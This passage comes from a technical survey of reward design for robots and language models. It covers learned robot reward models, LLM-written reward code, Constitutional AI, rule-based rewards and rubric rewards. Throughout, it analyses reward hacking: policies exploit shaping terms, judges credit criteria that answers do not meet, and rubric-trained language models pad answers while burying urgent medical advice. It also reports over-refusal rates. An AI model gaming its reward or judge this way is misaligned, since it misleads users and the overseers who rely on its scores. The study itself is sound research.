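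General models often detected when a robot dropped something, but they rarely lowered their scores after it put something in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a model has to check the instruction to recognize that a placement is wrong. Robometer detected 55% of the cases in which the robot lost progress it had made, and RoboReward detected none. These cases came from only seven attempts, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

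In the visibility suite, nearly every evaluator became less accurate when the camera hid the important part of the scene, and none could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. In 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, most general models still classified neighbouring frames as showing progress. But the prompt forced them to choose between "closer" and "further", so the test doesn't show how they would respond if "can't tell" were an option. When the models received the whole video, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is reasonable when nothing relevant is visible.

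Whether extra camera views help depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol judged changes more accurately when it received three views at once, which also worked better than taking a majority vote over its answers for the separate views. Flora-Rewarder did not benefit from extra views.

### How frame order conceals these errors

The clock gets a perfect VOC, so this measure can't distinguish tracking progress from tracking time, and developers who rely on it can easily overlook such errors. Training often makes this worse. If each frame is labeled t/T, the model learns to estimate how much of the recording has passed, which also earns a high VOC.

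Robometer's experiments show that VOC can miss a large improvement in a reward model. On the team's new recordings, a version trained only on progress labels had a VOC of 0.93, and the full version, which also learned from comparisons and failed attempts, had 0.94. Kendall's τ was 0.31 for the first version and 0.64 for the full one.

A better test would include attempts in which progress stops or reverses. It would separately measure how many drops in progress the model detects and how many of the drops it reports are real. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model that always reported progress would be right in about 90% of the intervals in RRM-Bench-1K.

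### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for filtering recordings and choosing the best of several attempts. Both uses need only a good ranking of finished attempts, and an occasional mistake does limited damage because no policy is learning to exploit it. The choice of evaluator still matters, since TOPReward picked the most complete attempt less often than random selection would have.

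The real-robot experiments with RoboReward show that a single score at the end of each attempt can also improve a policy that already partly works, but those runs lasted only 6,000 steps. Longer training gives a policy more opportunity to find errors in the reward model, and the CriticHack experiments showed that training against a fixed reward model can increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

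The case for a dense reward at every step is weaker. Robometer's step-by-step rewards improved policies even though it missed most falls in RRM-Bench-1K. Both results can hold because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully. The form of the reward probably matters too. If the reward at each step is the increase in the progress score, the intermediate scores cancel, as in reward shaping. Without discounting, the total then depends mainly on the final score, which the best models estimate most reliably. If the reward is the score itself, every error adds to the total, and a robot can keep collecting high rewards by waiting in a state that the model overrates. Rewarding the increase is therefore safer, though errors in the intermediate scores can still slow learning.

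Using a reward model to stop an attempt is riskier than using it to score one afterwards, because the model has to be right at a particular moment and every additional check is another chance for a false alarm. Robometer's success signal worked well enough to end attempts automatically in two experiments, but using RoboReward the same way reinforced mistakes. Requiring the signal to last for several frames would remove brief errors, but if the robot is holding the wrong object, the signal will be wrong in every frame. Stopping a robot when something goes wrong is harder still, because the models miss many falls and often report falls that never happened.

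### Training on real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that many of these errors occur because the training data contains too few real failures, and that developers can reduce the errors by collecting more failures. They tested this by adding information about failures to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of what usually goes wrong barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10%, even for pouring and using tools. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that failures from one task help with another.

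In the Robometer experiments, training on comparisons raised τ from 0.31 to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the data, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Recordings of failures were therefore useful even after the team had used edited recordings.

One objection is that the real problem is the sensors, since a camera can't measure force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same attempts correctly from video. This answers the objection for the errors they studied, but not for a peg that stops just short of its hole. Another proposal is to avoid collecting failures by having reward models estimate their own uncertainty, but it is very hard to calibrate a model's false positive rate from successes alone.

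Reward models trained on real failures still make errors. VLAC-Cut learned from recordings with failures and recoveries, and it was the best specialised model at detecting falls from a single camera in RRM-Bench-1K. Yet it gave half of the failed attempts in the first two suites a final score typical of a success, and detected only 15% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved. The kinds of failure in the training data probably matter as much as the number. For the mug, the most useful recordings would show it on the wrong shelf, on the right shelf beside a broken glass, and on the floor after first reaching the shelf, with labels for what went wrong and when.

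Developers would not have to cause most of these failures deliberately, because robots already fail during routine testing. Tian and colleagues urge laboratories and companies to stop discarding the recordings. RoboChallenge, the testing platform that supplied the videos for RRM-Bench-1K, lists 44,461 finished attempts by learned policies.

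## Having a language model write the reward code

The robot reward models described so far are neural networks, so an engineer can't look inside one to see why it gave a failed attempt a high score. A language model can instead write the reward as an ordinary program, which people can read and edit. This usually happens in a simulator, where the program has access to the exact position of every object. A typical method works as follows:

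1. The language model receives a description of the task and the names of the simulator's variables, often as part of the simulator's source code.
2. It writes a function that computes a reward from those variables at every step.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward.
4. A program measures how well the policy does the task and how each term of the reward changed during training. The language model receives these results and writes a revised function, and the loop repeats.

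For the mug, the model might write this function (in simplified Python, with distances in metres):

```python
def reward(gripper, mug, target, glass_just_broke):
    reach = exp(-10 * distance(gripper, mug))
    place = exp(-10 * distance(mug, target))
    done = 1 if distance(mug, target) < 0.02 else 0
    return 0.2 * reach + 0.5 * place + 10 * done - 5 * glass_just_broke
```

Here `target` is a spot on the shelf, and an attempt ends when `done` is 1 or after 200 steps. A policy can exploit `place`. If the arm has brought the mug to within 5 centimetres of the target by step 100, putting it down earns about 10.7 and ends the attempt. Holding it still earns 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.61 ≈ 0.5 per step, or about 50 over the remaining 100 steps, so the policy earns more by hovering beside the shelf.

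The weights are also wrong. The penalty for breaking a glass is 5 and the reward for placing the mug is more than 10, so an arm that can reach the shelf only by breaking a glass gets more reward if it breaks the glass.

### From templates to free-form code

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into two prompts. In the first, a language model fills in a template that describes the robot's motion in words. In the second, it turns that description into code that sets the parameters of reward terms written by engineers. This prevents many coding mistakes but limits the reward to what the engineers anticipated.

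In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes the whole reward function. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on its code did about as well as or better than those trained on expert-written rewards, and learned about as fast. The model could also revise the code after people gave feedback on a trained policy. *DrS* (2024) points out that the method assumes access to the task's source code and to a collection of instructions already paired with reward code.

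*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) dropped both the templates and the examples. GPT-4 received the task description and the code that defines the simulator's variables, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. Some didn't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did. The system trained a policy on each working candidate, kept the best one and asked GPT-4 for 16 variations on it. Each run had five rounds of 16 candidates, and the system did five runs from scratch, for up to 400 candidates per task.

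GPT-4 also received a *reward reflection*, a list of each reward term's values at intervals during training. A success rate alone doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, if `reach` climbed to 1 while `place` never changed, the arm has learned to hold the mug but not to carry it.

Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Ma and colleagues also say Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on 24 of the tasks (all 9 from the IsaacGym benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks from the Bi-DexHands benchmark). The comparison is also between the best of many Eureka candidates and a single human reward, although whoever wrote that one had probably tried several versions too. Language to Rewards kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind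 on the two-handed ones.

### The fitness score

Eureka chooses between candidates with a *fitness score* F, a program that already measures success. Ma and colleagues state the problem as finding

R* = argmax_R F( A_M(R) ),

where M is the environment without a reward and A_M(R) is the policy that a fixed learning algorithm produces when it trains on reward R. The sentence influences which candidates the language model proposes, but F alone determines which candidate the search keeps. The sentence therefore doesn't define the task by itself.

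The difference matters when F is cruder than the task description. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) lists the fitness scores for 17 benchmark tasks. In one task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. Its F is 1 whenever the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. A later study reported a 100% success rate for one method on this task. If it used the same check, the result shows that the spout always got that close to the bucket, but not whether any water was poured.

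Suppose F for the mug checks only the mug's final position. One candidate penalises broken glasses and produces a careful policy that succeeds 90% of the time. Another omits the penalty and produces a hasty policy that succeeds 95% of the time. The search keeps the second, even though the prompt included "without breaking the glasses" and the language model wrote the correct term for it in the first.

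Someone who already has F usually needs another reward because F is too sparse to learn from. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, reports success rates on the 20 two-handed tasks of 10.4% for policies trained directly on F, 45.9% for human-written rewards and 55.3% for Eureka's. Reward search is therefore mainly a way to shape a reward for a task that someone has already specified. Writing F is much easier than writing a good dense reward, since a few lines of code, a logical formula or a reward machine could check that the mug is in place and every glass is intact.

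### When nobody can write the fitness score

Without F, a language model can still write a reward from the sentence in one attempt, but there is then no way to tell whether the trained policy does the task. Researchers have tried several substitutes for F.

People can judge the policies. Text2Reward relies on human feedback for its revisions, and REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses such feedback to evolve a population of reward functions. Ma and colleagues showed that Eureka could improve a reward from written comments alone. Watching a one-minute video for each of 80 candidates would take 80 minutes, which is feasible, but someone who sees only one attempt per policy will miss rare failures.

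A vision-language model can take the person's place. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes RDA, which uses such a model's judgments of rollouts to align the reward code with the instruction. As with success classifiers, false positives matter most when real successes are rare. If only 4 of 80 candidates work and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the rest, about half of those that pass are failures.

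A third option is to have the language model rate the code before any training. Gao and colleagues prompt it to imagine how an expert would do the task and rate how well the reward matches, from −1 to 1. They use this rating alongside F, mainly early in the search when all the candidates score near zero, and reduce its weight later. Their results don't show that the rating could replace F.

### Getting more from each training run

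Training the policies accounts for nearly all of the cost. Gao and colleagues needed about 9 hours per IsaacGym task to test 80 candidates on four consumer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 3090), and about 40 hours per Bi-DexHands task to test 512. Using the language model for an 80-candidate search cost about 30 cents. Recent work therefore tries to find good rewards while training fewer policies.

Each round of Eureka builds on the best candidate from the previous round and discards the rest. RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues, keeps every candidate in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. It extends branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. The language model can change a reward's structure, adjust its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring candidates elsewhere in the tree, reason about the revisions that led to the current version, or write a deliberately different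 reward.

Even this kind of search wastes information. Li and colleagues examined 684 candidate rewards from a similar tree search and found that 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their own method, ARBO, uses a language model agent that can look up the code, scores, training curves and error messages of every earlier candidate and keeps notes on what to try next. With the same number of training runs, its success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the methods it was compared with, so its lead over the best of them was smaller. The agent can't run or edit the program that scores its candidates, a sensible precaution for any system that searches for high scores.

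*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves individual reward terms instead of whole reward functions. Each term, called a module, has a name and a description, and the reward is a weighted sum of the modules, R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a module. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous set of modules.

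MLREF also tries to correct wrong weights. Chen and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, argue that language models are good at identifying what matters in a task but poor at deciding how much each thing matters. They infer the weights from demonstrations, which aren't available here. MLREF instead combines the language model's suggested weights with the correlation between each module's value and the policy's performance during training. Without this step, average performance on three test tasks fell to 64% of the full method's. The correlation can mislead, though, since a module's value may rise only because the policy is succeeding for other reasons.

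Liu and colleagues compared the three methods using the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 80 training runs per task. On the IsaacGym scale, 0 means no better than training on F directly and 1 means as good as the human-written reward. The third column gives the average without the cabinet-opening task.

| Method | IsaacGym, 7 tasks | Without the cabinet | Bi-DexHands success, 10 tasks |
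|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 | 66.4% |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 | 65.1% |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 | 70.8% |

The cabinet task dominates the average because the human-written reward barely works there. Policies trained on it open the cabinet 11% of the time, compared with 4% for policies trained on F alone, so every 7 percentage points of success add one point to the score. MLREF's 99.7% success rate therefore scores 13.7 points. Without that task, Eureka has the highest average. On Bi-DexHands, MLREF has the highest average but the best result on only 2 of the 10 tasks.

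A better search may also matter less when the language model is stronger. In Gao and colleagues' results, again leaving out the cabinet, RF-Agent beats Eureka by 1.25 to 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini but only by 1.34 to 1.19 with GPT-4o, while Eureka leads in the table. The two studies trained their policies differently, so this is only a hint, but it suggests trying the simple method first when a strong model is available.

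Mo's method, CoUR, looks for terms that the language model seems unsure about. The model writes several versions of each term, and a program measures how similar they are in text and in meaning. The uncertainty of a term is

U = 1 − max(S_text, S_meaning),

where S_text and S_meaning are the two similarities. The model rewrites terms with a high U, and a statistical search then tunes the numbers in each term separately. CoUR scored 5.62 on nine IsaacGym tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka, and succeeded 65.6% of the time on the 20 two-handed tasks. The uncertainty scores reduced the training needed to reach a given performance by 20%.

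Agreement between versions doesn't make a term correct. Every version of `place` might reward closeness to the shelf at every step, and the arm would still hover. Tuning terms one at a time can also miss this kind of fault, because it lies in the balance between `place` and `done`.

### Rewarding progress by stage

The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell removes the reason to hover. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have the language model write code in that form. It divides the task into stages, such as "move to mug", "grasp mug" and "move to shelf", and writes one function that identifies the current stage and another, Φ, that measures overall progress. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

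γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ is a success.

With γ = 0.99, an arm that hovers at Φ = 0.9 now loses 0.009 reward per step. A poor Φ can slow learning but can't make hovering optimal.

When Zhang and colleagues used Φ itself as the reward, total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell. With the difference form, policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time on two long tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. The language model writes the code once, without a search, and training took 1 to 10 hours per task. The bonus in the reward still depends on the simulator's own success condition, so this method also needs F.

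### Measuring incentives among several agents

When several agents work together, a reward can also fail by crediting the wrong agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make soup. In one layout, a counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only three-onion soups earn points, but the game's built-in shaping gives a bonus of 5 for picking up any cooked soup. Policies trained with this shaping delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them invalid and nearly all made with a single onion.

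Urgun and Gungor wrote a program that detects such incentives directly. It takes a recorded situation, simulates one step in which a chef acts and one in which the chef does nothing, and compares the rewards. If picking up a worthless soup earns more than standing still, the program reports the gap. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then uses these measurements to revise the reward.

A version that removed the bad incentive by penalising both invalid cooking and invalid pickups scored 0, because the chefs stopped delivering anything. The score rose to 110.7 once the reward also shared credit for useful ingredients between the chefs and gave a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. Over five new training runs, the final reward averaged 87.2, compared with 65.1 for a Eureka-style search and 37.3 for the same agent without the measurements. With twice as much training, the final reward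 scored 168.0 and the Eureka-style search 163.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. The measurements may therefore mainly speed up learning here.

The effect of credit was much clearer. When Urgun and Gungor gave all the credit for placing ingredients to the chef who put them in the pot, the average score fell to 0.4, even though the same behaviour earned the team the same total reward. The other chef no longer gained anything from passing ingredients across and stopped doing so. This effect applies only to learning algorithms that give each agent its own reward. The final choice between candidates still depended on the game's score, which serves as F.

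### Rewards that fit only one set-up

Trial and error is also risky when people do it. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Booth and colleagues' paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warns that a reward tuned this way can overfit to one learning algorithm and can work badly with another, or even with different settings of the same one.

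An automated search runs the same process with many more trials. Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF each test all their candidates with a single algorithm, so the best candidate's score may partly reflect that algorithm's quirks or luck.

*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) gives an example of generated rewards losing an early lead over an expert's reward. F was the amount of data a satellite network delivers per second. To save time, the search trained on each candidate for only 0.2 seconds of simulated time and stopped when one beat the expert's reward, which took three rounds. After longer training, in a 12-second test, the reward from Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 1,410 megabits per second, the one from GPT-5.4 delivered 1,324, and the expert's delivered 1,452. These differences are within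 the variation between runs, but neither generated reward kept the lead that got it selected. Retraining on the winning reward with new random seeds and a second algorithm would help check whether its lead is real, and would add only a few runs to a search of 80 or more.

Generated code also depends on the simulator's variables, so training on a real robot would require a detector for every variable in the code. A policy trained in simulation no longer needs the reward, so it can run on a real robot if it was trained to use the robot's own sensors.

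A harder limit is that the code can't reward anything the simulator doesn't represent. In their prompt, Gao and colleagues forbid the language model to introduce new input variables. If the simulator treats the glasses as unbreakable blocks, `glass_just_broke` doesn't exist, and the model has to leave breakage out of the reward or use a substitute, such as contact force.

### Reading and editing the code

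The main advantage of reward code is that an engineer can find and correct a fault directly. An engineer who notices the mug robot hovering can replace `reach` and `place` with how much each has increased since the previous step, so that the robot earns nothing for holding the mug motionless. The engineer can then raise the penalty for broken glasses and retrain. Correcting the same fault in a neural reward model would take new training examples and might change its scores in other situations.

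Reading the code still takes care, because its labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues print a reward for tossing an object from one hand to the other that includes a "smooth movement penalty", with a comment about encouraging fluid motion. The formula is 0.01 times the distance between the two hands, so it penalises hands that are far apart, however smoothly they move. RF-Agent has the language model rewrite its description of each reward after the code is finished, partly to catch such mismatches.

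Even when reward code is correctly labelled, reading it isn't enough to predict how a policy will respond. In Overcooked's code, a cooked soup earns 5 points regardless of its ingredients. To predict that the policy would make one-onion soups, a reader would also have had to work out that they were the easiest way to earn those points.

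## Rewarding language models from written principles and rubrics

Reward code for a simulated robot can look up the position of every object, but no variable records whether medical advice is sound. To train a language model on open-ended questions, developers therefore often write down what a good answer needs and prompt a judge model to grade answers against those criteria.

The terms used for robots also apply to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. A whole answer is one trajectory, and it usually gets a single reward at the end. A demonstration would be an expert's answer to the question. If the question is a sum, a program can compare the final number with the correct one. But if a parent writes that their three-week-old baby has a fever, many different answers would be good, and often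 nobody has written a reference answer to compare them with.

The written specification can be general or specific. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses "constitution" for principles that apply to every question and "rubric" for criteria adapted to a particular question. A constitution might favour the less harmful of two answers, while a rubric for the parent's question could require the answer to recommend urgent medical care.

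### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
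2. In the critique step, it points out what is harmful in its own answer, guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. In the revision step, it rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It repeats the critique and revision until there are four revisions, and the team then trains a fresh model to imitate them.
4. In the AI-preference stage, this new model writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model picks the better one according to a random principle from a second list of 16.
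5. These choices train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

The AI made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied 135,296 for helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. This evaluation was somewhat biased towards the new method, because the workers were told to prefer answers that explained their objection over answers that avoided the subject, and the workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction.

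Using more principles did not raise the revised answers' harmlessness scores, and large models revised almost as well without writing a critique first. Training for too long produced an early case of reward hacking. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling users that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewording the principles to discourage overreaction. They also trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities, such as 60% for the first answer, instead of treating each choice as certain.

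Anthropic still trains its models from a written constitution. The previous version listed separate principles. The version presented in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Human annotators have the same problem when instructions are vague. In one experiment at OpenAI, some of them favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to people elsewhere. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the answer contains a short apology" and "the answer criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability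 φᵢ that each one is true, and the reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Some of the φᵢ describe combinations of propositions, such as an ideal refusal.

To set the weights, the team generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them using their written rules. A program then chose weights that, as far as possible, made the better answer in each pair score at least 1 point higher. There are about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting them takes minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to improve the prompts for the grading model.

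The table shows how people rated the trained models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules greatly reduced needless refusals, but they let through some disallowed content that the human labels prevented. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, which is why even the model with no safety training scores higher than the one with human labels. A developer who considers a single unsafe answer very serious might prefer the human labels. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model judged 44% of the propositions correctly, and the largest judged 94% correctly.

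### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rules for refusing requests can cover many prompts at once, but what makes medical advice good depends on the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore gave each question its own rubric. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labels them essential, important, optional or pitfall. For a question about treating a patient's acidosis, one essential criterion is a clear recommendation of about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.
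2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge marks each criterion cⱼ as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.
4. A program computes the weighted sum, r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k). Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A pitfall describes an error to avoid, and an answer meets it by avoiding the error.
5. The policy update compares each answer with the others to the same question. The *advantage* of answer i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, taken over the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

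This form of update is called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). In a variant of the procedure, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single holistic score, which replaces steps 3 and 4.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several ways of computing the reward on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%. When the judge used a rubric to give one overall score, the result was 32.0% if the model writing the rubric saw only the question, and 35.9% if it also saw a reference answer. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%. An expert's reference answer is in effect a demonstration, so the relevant gain when there are no demonstrations is from 23.9% to 32.0%.

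GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the policies and graded them afterwards, so part of the gain could reflect that judge's biases. Such bias less easily explains the improvement on a multiple-choice science test, where scores rose by up to 7% relative to plain ratings.

### How a weighted sum can favour the worse answer

Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby gives a weight of 3 to one decisive criterion, that the answer recommends urgent medical care, and a weight of 1 to each of six minor criteria. Two of the minor criteria are about the urgent advice, requiring that it come first and that the answer explain why fever is dangerous at this age. The other four concern fluids, clothing, how to take a temperature and a sympathetic tone.

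One answer recommends urgent care at the start, explains why and stops. It scores (3 + 2)/9 = 5/9. Another answer says at the start that fever can be dangerous at this age and that the parent should watch the baby closely, then covers the other minor criteria. It never tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor. If the judge accepts its opening as meeting both criteria about the advice, this answer meets all six minor criteria and scores 6/9. If these are the only two answers in the group, the good one has an advantage of −1 and the dangerous one +1, so training makes the dangerous answer more likely.

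The decisive criterion and the two minor ones about the advice could instead be grouped, earning 5 points only if an answer meets all three. The first answer would still score 5/9, but the second would get nothing for the group and score 4/9, so their advantages would swap.

A larger weight for the decisive criterion could also reverse this ranking. With a weight of 5, the scores would be 7/11 and 6/11. But each minor criterion would still add to the score of an answer that misses the decisive one. If recognising emergencies is hard for the policy and adding tips about fluids is easy, training will mostly teach it to add tips.

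*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. When the reward was a weighted sum, naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### When the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet

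In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained policies on medical and science questions with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

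With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The panel can make mistakes, but it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

These errors also affected the quality of the answers. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

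The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a passage on the right topic that did not make the required point. Splitting such two-part criteria in two should therefore prevent some false positives.

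### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

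The likely reason is that most criteria reward an answer for containing something. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts an answer should include, but they cannot list every false or irrelevant statement it might make. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is correlational, since the team did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

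*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives partial evidence, in medicine, that judges without a rubric are not simply reacting to length. It uses physician-written criteria that played no part in training to measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, which it calls appropriateness. Training on a weighted sum raised the policy's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

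The result does not hold in every domain. In creative and other writing, where extra detail may do less harm, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and two judges who were not given a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and the other preferred it in 1%, so it is unclear whether training made the answers better or worse.

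### Stronger judges and checkable criteria

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for wrongly credited criteria, and it also limited the damage from gaps in the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even a perfect judge would not penalise something the rubric doesn't mention.

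For some criteria, a program can make the final decision. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. If a criterion asks for a particular time, number or position, a language model copies the value from the answer being graded, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. An ordinary judge marks the remaining criteria.

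Adding the program lowered the false-positive rate modestly, from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers written to fool the judge and from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that never stated a final result. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% with or without it, so a test on ordinary answers alone would not have shown the benefit. The method needs a known correct value for each criterion it checks, and many open-ended questions have few such values.

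Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if an answer clearly fails any essential criterion. In the fever example, the dangerous answer would get 0 instead of 6/9. This rule is stricter than grouping, but it makes the reward sparse if the policy nearly always misses an essential criterion.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a model finds a shortcut that satisfies a fixed rubric, the rubric rewards that shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time it computes a reward. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This needs no extra calls to the judge.

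They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on separate benchmarks. With all criteria kept, the medical policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Smaller models gained 0 to 5 points.

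Criterion dropout mainly slows the decline after a policy reaches its peak score. The science policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with it, and the peaks were about equally high. Each setting had only one training run. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

Randomly leaving out criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved results for every model size.

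However, dropout doesn't correct a bad ranking. It omits the decisive criterion as often as the minor ones, which makes it harder to rely on any one criterion, including the most important one. Averaged over many random selections, the dangerous answer about the baby would still have more points.

### Grouping criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the grouping of criteria directly. Its method, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group scores 1 if the answer meets all of its criteria and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. A language model also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

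The table compares medical policies trained with different rewards. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
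| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

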